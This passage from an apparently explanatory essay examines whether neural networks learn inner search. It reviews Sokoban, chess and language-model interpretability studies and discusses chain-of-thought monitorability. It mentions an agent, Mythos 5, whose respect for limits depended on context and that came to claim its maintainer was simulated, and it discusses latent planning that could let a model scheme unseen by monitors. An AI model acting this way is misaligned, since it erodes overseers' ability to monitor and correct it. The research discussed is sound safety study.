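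A test of messiness would have to look at how a system's parts depend on one another. Marking a new location redirected the maze agent without retraining, as we would expect from a clean design, but the agent also had a second target that marking the location did not remove. Mythos 5 applied flexible skills to whatever task it was given, which looks clean, but its respect for limits seems to have depended on the situation, which looks messy. The two descriptions can therefore apply to different parts of the same system.

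### When is it one objective with conditions?

Someone who thinks that each unintended goal comes from a single inner objective can reply that the objective is conditional, as Hubinger told Barnett about the switch-case agent. The maze agent's objective would be to reach the cheese if it looks close and the corner otherwise. A model with a trigger would have the objective of being helpful unless the trigger appears.

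We can test this redescription, like the calculator's objective, by checking whether it predicts new behavior. Suppose a researcher watches the maze agent in 100 mazes, finds a distance at which it usually switches from one target to the other, and uses that distance to predict its choices in 1,000 new mazes. If the predictions are accurate, the two-part objective captures something real about the agent, whereas an objective that needs 90 conditions to describe 100 mazes captures almost nothing. Even accurate predictions would not show that the network represents the objective or searches with it, because two competing reactions could produce the same switch.

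For Mythos 5, the obvious version is "do whatever gets the flag, but condemn attacks when someone asks about them". This fits the main results, but Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about the maintainer after each turn of the runs with all 16 additions. The further the model got with its task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support that answer. So its answer depended on what it had been doing, not only on being asked.

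Hubinger worried less about fixed conditions than about a case like this, in which an agent's objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization. Suppose an agent's caution has a strength of 3, its drive to finish a task has a strength of 2, and every step it spends on the task adds 0.1 to the drive. Anyone who inspects the agent at the start will find that caution is stronger. After ten steps the two are equal, and at the eleventh the drive is stronger. Whether the agent gets that far depends on the plans it chooses, which depend on the strengths of its caution and drive at the time.

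Let cₜ be the context at step t, including everything the agent has done so far. Suppose the active objective is Uₜ = G(cₜ) and the agent's choice helps determine cₜ₊₁. Then G is technically a single objective with conditions, but nobody can tell which condition will apply at step 50 without working out what the agent will do in the first 49 steps. Calling G a single objective therefore doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict by simulating the agent.

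Language models have an obvious way to form such a loop, because each token they write becomes part of the context for the next. The AISI result is only suggestive, since it concerns the model's answers about the maintainer, not its goals. Hubinger thought that these loops could be many layers deep and hard to disentangle, but that the agent's robust capabilities would still come from search. If he is right about search, such a network would contain an inner optimizer with no fixed inner objective for researchers to find.

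## What did researchers find inside a network that learned to plan in Sokoban?

Researchers have studied inner search most closely in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network's task never changes, so its objective should be easier to find than one that shifts as an agent acts.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one such mistake can make a level impossible to finish. Even putting a box on a target can be a mistake if it blocks the way to another target. A good player foresees these problems before the first push, so the game is a common test for planning programs.

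The levels in these studies have an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. In the version that most of the later work analyzes, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. A 30-step solution that never takes a box off a target earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points, and a 40-step one earns 10. Shorter solutions earn more, but finishing the level affects the score far more than saving a few steps.

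### A network with no built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, to play Sokoban. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, so it does nine layers of computation in sequence. Its memory lasts from one move to the next. Each layer stores its results in 32 channels, which are grids that match the level square by square. The layer applies the same weights at every square.

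The network learned from reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure or copy of the game's rules for simulating moves. But it solved 99% of the test levels after a billion steps of training, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in way to simulate possible futures.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by the network's behavior, not its internal mechanism. In one test, they made the trained network start each level with up to ten actions that did nothing, to see whether it benefited from more time to compute. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

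Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found a similar effect. Six extra thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%. They also noticed that the agent often walked in circles before touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. When they gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to pace to give itself more time to think. In levels that it could solve only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

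A network that can continue a computation from one move to the next also seems to need fewer layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents under a small computing budget for each move. The best agent with this ability had four layers and outscored the best agent without it, which had eight.

None of this proves that the network searches. The researchers already called their copy of the network a mesa-optimizer when they announced it in a forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*. A commenter asked how they knew that it used the extra time to look ahead. It might instead be computing more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network would. That would not be enough to make it a mesa-optimizer, because the 2019 definition requires a search.

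### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans inside the network. For each square of the level, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the picture of the level did much worse, so the network had computed something that was not obvious from the picture.

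The arrows also changed in ways that suggested planning. Some routes grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, 200 with routes for the agent and 200 with routes for a box. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box toward the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of the agent levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Changes of a similar size in random directions worked in 4% to 34% of levels.

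Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels in 2024. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Using it to redirect a box to a particular neighboring square worked only 49.3% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they only had to send the box in at least one other direction without obviously trapping it. For the agent's own movements, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

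A plan in this sense is a sequence of future actions, and a network could produce one without considering any others. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was but did not find one. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions the search algorithm A* examined to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and select the best.

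### How routes grow and compete

A year later, much of the same team changed its mind in *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which examined the network's weights as well as its activations. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. A version of the work appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

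Each of the simplest path channels stands for one direction. If the "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A route that goes down two squares and then right appears as two active squares in the "box down" channel followed by a row of active squares in the "box right" channel.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network deals with this by keeping some channels for roughly the next ten moves and others for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Once the first box has crossed, the plan for the second box shifts from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

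The network starts a route at both ends. Some weights detect a box and activate squares in front of it, while others detect a target and activate the squares from which a box could arrive. Other weights then extend each piece of the route one square at a time. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that make it turn, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

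Walls and targets add negative activity, which stops the route from growing past them. If a route reaches a dead end, the negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few squares. Another branch can then grow.

At each square, the short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another. A small example with invented numbers shows how this settles a close contest. Let D and R be the strengths of "down" and "right" at the box, and suppose each round of computation changes them by

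D → 1.5D − 0.5R and R → 1.5R − 0.5D.

If D starts at 1.0 and R at 0.9, the 0.1 gap between them doubles every round. After four rounds D is 1.75 and R is 0.15, and in the fifth R falls below zero. The real network also limits how large the activations can get. Its suppression developed after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

### Two levels, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues made a simple level in which a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. In the first moments of the level, fragments of both routes are already visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box. The fragments then grow toward each other, turn where necessary, and stop at the target.

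By the end of the next step, the "down" channel is stronger than the "right" channel at the box because it reinforces itself slightly more, and the "right" route fades. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the suppression between the channels determines which route remains active.

Once the network has a route for the box, other channels copy it, shifted by one square, to mark where the agent must stand to push. They also compute the agent's path there. A last group selects the next move and passes it to the output.

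A larger level shows the pruning. A route growing upward from the target reached a junction where it could continue upward or turn. It continued upward, hit a wall, turned, and hit another. Negative activity from the second wall then spread back along the route and weakened the choice to continue upward at the junction. The other branch grew instead and joined the route from the box.

The researchers repeated this level but forced the activity at the second wall to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. The researchers tried the same change on 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The change prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative activity has other uses in the short-term channels, such as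 the suppression between directions.

### How much the account explains

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should do badly without their memory. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of these channels with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting from an empty memory. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Replacing the contents of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Replacing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

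They also changed the activity of particular channels to see whether they could make the agent take a different action.

| What the researchers used to redirect the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that send the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| The 2024 probe for box movements | 82.5% |
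| The 2024 probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are weak evidence of planning, because those channels carry a decision the network has already made. The box-movement channels are better evidence. They outperform the probe only slightly, but the probe's 82.5% is its best-case figure. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included times when it was.

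The account also led to a successful repair. The original network solves the larger level with the junction on a 20-by-20 grid but fails on a 40-by-40 version, because its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. It had trained only on small levels, where routes did not need to go further. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, the routes lasted longer and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. (To run the network on large grids at all, they had to replace its output layers, which work only for the original size.)

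Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and the same pattern of growth from both ends. Most of them also showed clear suppression between directions. The algorithm is therefore not specific to one training run, though all five networks have the same architecture.

Some of the behavior remains unexplained. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan wins, for no reason related to the plans' quality.

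### Is it an inner optimizer?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues pointed to TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search, and suggested that a more ordinary network might learn something similar. Taufeeque and colleagues believe they have found such a network. They note that earlier work called transformers mesa-optimizers for doing linear regression in context, which they consider "hardly agentic behavior". But the Sokoban network acts in an environment, and they say it settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

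The 2019 definition requires a space of candidates, a search for those that score high, and an objective that the system explicitly represents.

The network can have two candidate routes for the same box active at once, and it can drop one and develop another. It treats each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan, but the network doesn't represent several complete solutions to a level at once. This is a modest search by Vendrov's standard, which is based on how many candidates a process evaluates.

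It also compares them, since the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one and the agent follows the stronger. But it makes this comparison at individual squares, and no part of the network is known to compute a total value for a whole plan. The strength of a direction at a square still depends partly on the rest of the route, because activity spreads along the route from both ends. A distant wall can therefore weaken a choice at a junction, so the process is more than a set of reflexes like those in Barnett's three-rule lander.

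It is doubtful that the network represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare its path activations to a value function, which in a planning program estimates how good a position or plan is. The comparison partly fits, because the path activations determine which routes survive. But they also store the plan itself, and they do not match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because they do not represent how long a route is.

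The network still usually picks the shortest route, because short routes finish growing first. If a route grows by one square at each end in every round, a 7-square route joins up in four rounds and a 13-square route in seven. By the seventh round, the short route has suppressed the long one.

The researchers tested this explanation on a level with routes of those lengths. They set the network's memory so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, of 13 squares, which reached the target with stronger activity because it arrived in a straight line. When the longer route lacked its last three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. It was following whichever route connected to the target first or, in a tie, the one that connected more strongly. In the tie, which the researchers had created artificially, this meant choosing a route that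 would score about 0.6 points lower.

Many ordinary algorithms also favor short routes without measuring them. Breadth-first search, the maze program described earlier, finds a shortest route because it reaches nearby squares before distant ones. It needs an explicit test for whether it has reached the target, but it does not need to store a preference for shorter routes. Similarly, some of the Sokoban network's channels mark the targets, so it represents where the boxes should go, but its preference for getting them there quickly comes from the way its plans grow.

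The network may still estimate the length of a route. Like the CoinRun agent, it has a separate critic that predicts future reward. The researchers think this critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but in their account it plays no part in choosing between routes.

On a strict reading, the network meets the first two requirements and only part of the third. The researchers' descriptions vary. On one slide of their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they say they can identify "sort of a value function" and call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". In the abstract of the 2026 version, they describe a "planning-like algorithm" and do not mention a value function.

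Whether the Sokoban network counts as an optimizer also depends on how general an optimizer has to be. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier project at the same organization, FAR AI, describes a maze network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points, but says it could pursue very few kinds of goal. The Sokoban network is more capable and plans routes to targets wherever they are. But the interventions mostly changed its plans, not the standard by which it judges them. Wentworth's definition of search would require that someone could give the network a different aim, such as keeping boxes away from targets, and the interventions do not show that this is possible.

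### Search without a separate objective

This mechanism does a partial search. It builds some plans and compares them, but only locally, and the result depends heavily on learned biases, such as a tendency to go straight. The network is a loss minimizer in the weak sense, but that description leaves out the planning. The term "inner optimizer" is also an awkward fit, because it suggests an objective that researchers could read off and compare with the reward, and the path activations are not quite that.

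A researcher who took those activations to be the network's whole objective would find no penalty for length in them, and would predict that the agent takes long routes as readily as short ones. In normal levels that prediction would usually be wrong. A researcher who inferred the objective from ordinary play would conclude that the agent prefers short routes, and would fail to predict that it chooses the 13-square route. Predicting both cases requires knowing how the search works.

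The order in which an agent builds plans can make its choices depart from what the reward favors. Step 4 of the argument, which traces every unintended goal to an inner optimizer, therefore needs more care even when a network does search.

A defender of the dichotomy could reply that the network's real objective is to follow the first route that connects. That description is short and correctly predicts what happened when the researchers changed how much of each route was missing, so it is much better than the calculator's objective. But it describes the network's procedure rather than an objective the network represents and uses. The defender can count the network as an inner optimizer only by dropping the requirement that the objective be explicit.

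Researchers may have no single place to inspect or correct a network's goal. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents search internally, people will be able to "find, audit, and correct their goals". But in the Sokoban network, correcting the preference for short routes would mean changing how quickly different kinds of route grow, which would also affect whether the agent finds a route at all.

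The network also does not pursue a harmful or even a clearly unintended goal. It pushes boxes onto targets, as it was rewarded for doing, and its creators call the mismatch over length benign. It is evidence that ordinary training can produce inner search, but not that such a search tends to acquire the wrong goal.

It is less clear how often other networks learn to search this way. The memory of DRC(3,3) is a grid of the same shape as the Sokoban board, so it is well suited to storing a route square by square and extending it with the same weights everywhere. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, but Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a different algorithm.

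## How far ahead do chess networks and language models plan?

The Sokoban network can carry a plan from one move to the next, but the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero has to do all its work on a move in a single pass. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead in the Leela network and reported the results in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

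The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it assigns a probability to each legal move. Leela normally combines it with a hand-coded search, which the researchers left out. The network learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela ran, so its training was amortization.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares on the board, much as a language model does for each token in its input. The researchers could therefore change the activations at one square and see whether the network's choice of move changed.

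### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a known best line that includes the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they wouldn't know which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

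In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't see the checkmate. Sacrifices like this are common in the selected puzzles. In 83% of those puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects described below were weaker in the remaining puzzles, and the researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

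### Interfering with a future move

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity the altered board produced there. They measured the damage using the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

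Replacing the layer 10 activity at the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the player's two moves. The log odds fell by an average of only 0.55 when they replaced the activity at whichever of these squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

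In the knight puzzle, the most important square in the early layers was h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would give checkmate two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight had to go on the current move.

One attention head, a component that passes information between positions, seems to contribute to this shift from the follow-up to the first move. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. When the researchers cut only the connection that carries information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting all 4,095 other connections at once lowered the log odds much less.

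Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. In the knight puzzle, this would hide what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested this way, but blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

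They also trained a probe to find the follow-up move's landing square, given the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time when it read activations from after layer 12, and 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% is partly due to the choice of puzzles, all of which have a single best line that the network got right. The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy.

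### From one line to several

A network can look ahead along a single line without searching. If each player has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30³ = 27,000 possible sequences of a move, a reply and a follow-up. The network might examine only one of them, which some other process would have to pick out. In the knight puzzle, the network might pick out the sacrifice through a learned pattern, then use look-ahead to confirm that it leads to checkmate. Sourbut would count this as a search if the network could have rejected the sacrifice. The 2019 definition is stricter because it requires a search among options, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

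Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer lines of play and alternative lines. In most types of puzzle, activity at the square where the player's third move lands affected the network's choice of first move. A probe could also identify the square where the player's fourth move lands, which is the seventh move of the line counting the opponent's replies. The probe's accuracy was low, but higher than on a network with random weights.

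The mechanism depended heavily on the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when the line ended in checkmate. A different head was more active in longer lines without checkmate. When the first three moves of a line all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

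But the same head responded to the same pattern of captures whether the pattern came at the start of the line or later. Cruz concludes that the network has learned mechanisms that work at several depths instead of a separate rule for each depth. These mechanisms are more general than Barnett's lander rules, though particular patterns still trigger them.

To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz found 609 positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of around one half. The two moves had follow-ups on different squares. Replacing the network's activity at one line's follow-up square often raised the probability of the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, much as two routes compete in the Sokoban network.

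This brings the network closer to the 2019 definition, but the comparison covers only two lines, in positions selected because the network was undecided. Neither study traces the comparison to an explicit objective, and Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching might explain the results. Even if the network searches, its apparent aim is to win, which is the goal its developers intended.

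### Planning a rhyme

Some language models also prepare for words they have not yet written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, features for possible rhyming words, including "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers changed these features, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

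The second effect is important because a probe can often predict a later word that the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, yet the task requires no planning. They therefore define latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write out, by two causal conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that

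1. causes the model to output that word or concept later, and
2. causes the model to write a context that suits it.

In forward planning, a model represents a word early and uses that representation to write the word later, while in backward planning the representation affects the words leading up to it. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" in any case.

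### Why the model writes "an"

To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a language model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. A researcher who worked on Claude gave a similar example, "An astronomer", in the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, and called it "very, very small scale planning".

A simplified calculation shows what a planning feature contributes. English uses "a" more often than "an", so suppose the model starts with a preference of 2 for "a". Let s be the push toward "an" that comes from features representing "accountant". Considering only these two words,

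P(an) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − s)).

The model writes "an" 12% of the time with no push, 27% with a push of 1, and 88% with a push of 4. Multiplying a push of 1 by five raises the probability from 27% to 95%. The model ordinarily prefers "a", which is already correct for "biologist", so removing the planning features should make little difference there.

Hanna and Ameisen found this pattern in Qwen-3, a family of open language models. They tested five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

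| Size of Qwen-3 model | Does it write "an" when it should? | When are planning features active? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never, since it always chooses "a" | Seldom |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often at the larger size | Much more when the model is right |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Often, whether the model is right or wrong |

Setting the planning features to zero on examples that a model had got right caused it to make more mistakes on words that need "an". Multiplying the features by five on examples it had got wrong made it do much better on those words. Neither change had much effect on words that need "a".

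Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features had raised the score of "an" directly, as they do in the formula, by boosting them while holding the model's other features fixed. The benefit largely disappeared. The word "accountant" therefore seems to influence the article partly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This explanation is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the model has to work out the number before it can choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could do the subtraction but failed to use the result when choosing the verb one word earlier, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

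### Where the planning runs out

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed the couplet with a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and with at least a matching vowel about 80%.

The language model usually produced a rhyme without planning the whole second line, which it began with little preparation. As it approached the end, features for "near the end of a line" became active and caused it to attend to the last word of the first line. It then copied features for that word's sound, which raised the scores of words that rhyme.

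The researchers then steered the models by replacing the sound features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so they planned forward. The earlier words in the second line often changed too, but the changes didn't prepare for the new rhyme. Given a second line without its last word, a steered model was about as likely to supply the new rhyme whether the line was the original or one it had written under steering.

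Steering brought out more planning, though over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the larger models used features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night". When the researchers boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led to the word, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often. But the result depended on the strength of the boost, and few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the context to suit the word.

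*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results. Across 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, it finds that steering changes both forward and backward planning in rhyming and question answering. These results may be closer to Hanna and Ameisen's than they look. Steering changed the middle of the line in their couplets too, but they also required the new words to make the new rhyme more likely.

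Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because choosing an article and setting up a rhyme need different mechanisms. A model may therefore learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of lowering its loss. Ordinary training on text also makes planning less necessary. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" at the next step. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs must continue from its mistakes, so planning may be more useful to it.

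The paper also found no single planning mechanism that a Qwen-3 model uses for every task. Each model seems to learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks that matter most for its loss. The models therefore look more like collections of small planning tricks than systems with a general search.

### Why a planned word is not yet a goal

While Claude is writing its line, the planned word "rabbit" has some features of a goal. The model represents the word before writing it and chooses earlier words that lead to it. But the model sets this target only for the current line. If the user next asks for a couplet about a house, there is no reason to expect the model to keep choosing words that lead to "rabbit".

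A goal, in the sense relevant to the dichotomy, would explain which targets the model sets across many situations. A person who wants to sell carrots might write a rhyme about a rabbit, put up a poster and call a shop, all for the same purpose. Finding a "rabbit" feature in a model would not reveal such a purpose, because a model that was only completing the couplet could have the same feature. Likewise, knowing that Leela's line includes the rook's move to h4 doesn't settle whether the network has a standing goal of winning.

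Planning a word can also be a way to predict text well. To give "An" a high probability in the right places, a model has to work out that a word like "astronomer" is coming. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* had conceded that the underlying model might plan in this sense. Such a model would plan internally but have no goal that conflicts with its training, so it would still be a loss minimizer only in the weak sense.

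A model with a wrong goal could use the same ability. Hanna and Ameisen raise the possibility that strong latent planning would let a model scheme, or work toward a secret goal, without writing anything a monitor could read. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size.

### Search in written reasoning

Many language models no longer have to fit a plan into one forward pass. As OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains, modern reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Suppose a user asks such a model for the fastest way to a meeting. The model writes that the train takes four hours, the flight takes five, including two at each end, and driving takes six. It then recommends the train. This is a search in the ordinary sense, because the model listed three candidates, scored them and picked the best.

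Whether the model is therefore an inner optimizer depends on what we count as the system. No single pass through the network has to compare the three journeys. One pass produces a token of the sentence about the train, and a much later pass reads the finished list. The search takes place outside any single pass, but inside the larger system made up of the network and the text it writes and reads back.

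I think the wider boundary is usually better for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. That training rewards the result of the whole process, so the base objective selects the process as a whole. The written reasoning also functions much like the memory in the Sokoban network, which stores a partial plan for later steps to extend. The narrower boundary makes more sense for a model trained only to predict existing text, because its training scores each prediction separately.

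Even with the wider boundary, the objective doesn't match the 2019 account, in which training produces the inner objective. In the example, the model compares journeys by time because the user asked for the fastest one. If the user had asked for the cheapest, the same weights would have compared prices. The criterion is explicit, but it comes from the prompt. And if the user asks for the capital of France, the model may answer without comparing anything, so the same network can be part of an optimizer in one conversation and not in another.

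A wrong outcome could also come from the plans a model proposes rather than the criterion it uses to choose among them. Suppose each proposed plan independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, and a harmful plan always scores best on the stated criterion. With three candidates, the model has about a 3% chance of picking a harmful plan. With the same criterion and 100 candidates, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether the fault lies in the proposals or in a criterion that fails to exclude them, the harm doesn't require a hidden inner objective.

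The written comparison may not determine the answer. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* pointed out that Claude's rhyming resembles its faked reasoning on a math problem. In both cases, the model chose the ending first and then wrote the steps that led to it. If a reasoning model chose the train before it wrote down any times, the list would justify a choice already made inside the network.

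### Harder problems without visible reasoning

Models are becoming able to do more without writing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before their release and finds that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

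One of the tests used math problems that the models had to solve without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had reached problems worth about 6 minutes. (The times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models took.)

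This is a large change from the small plans in Qwen-3, but a model can solve a hard problem without searching. For example, the small transformer that traced branching paths backward never had to choose between alternatives. GPT-6 Astra might solve its problems by doing a long calculation, recognizing familiar types of problems, or trying several approaches and dropping the ones that fail.

Lower loss seems to be part of the reason for the growth. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their perplexity before fine-tuning is lower. Perplexity is e^L, where the loss L is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability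 of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

Perplexity is therefore the pretraining loss on another scale. As a model gets better at minimizing that loss in the weak sense, it also gets better at working through problems internally. Pressure toward lower loss may be one cause of internal search, even though the dichotomy treats a faithful loss minimizer and a network with an inner search as alternatives.

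Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. If the reports are right, the model could search within a single forward pass without learning a separate copy of its evaluation procedure for each use.

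## Which tests would tell these accounts apart?

We can't tell whether a network searches by watching it go to the wrong place, just as we can't tell from GPT-6 Astra's math scores. To distinguish the accounts, we need tests for which they predict different results.

### Six tests and five accounts

The tests below assume that researchers can read and change a network's activations. They can train a probe to read out its future steps, or rewrite the plan or replace the goal that it represents. They can also give it more time to compute, remove some of its parts, and test it on larger or unfamiliar problems. The table gives the result we would typically expect from each test under each account. A "full inner optimizer" here is a network that compares many plans using one objective that it represents.

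| Test | Heuristic ensemble | Lookup-like circuit | Context-dependent policy | Partial search | Full inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read out future steps | Little beyond what the input gives away | The stored route, if it stores whole routes | Varies with the context | Part of a route, which improves as the network computes | Several whole plans, including rejected ones |
| Change the plan | No plan to change | The network follows the new route | Works only where a plan is in use | The network follows the new route or repairs it | The network may return to a better plan |
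| Swap the goal | Only rules that use the edited feature change | Works only for goals with stored answers | Changes behavior in some contexts | Works for targets like those in training | All behavior serves the new goal |
| Add computation | Little gain | No gain | Varies with the context | A gain that soon levels off | Continued gains on harder problems |
| Remove parts | Many small, specific losses | Loss of particular answers | One tendency disappears and another takes over | Long routes fail before short ones | Losing the objective or the search affects every task |
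| Larger or unfamiliar problems | Fails where familiar cues mislead | Fails where stored pieces don't fit | The apparent goal may change | Works up to some length or complexity | Finds new means to the same goal |

A real network can mix these types, for example by searching in one situation and following rules in another, so a result from one situation cannot classify the whole network. The Sokoban network fits the partial search column best because it usually followed box plans that researchers had edited, solved more levels with extra thinking time, and needed larger weights before its routes could cross a 40-by-40 grid.

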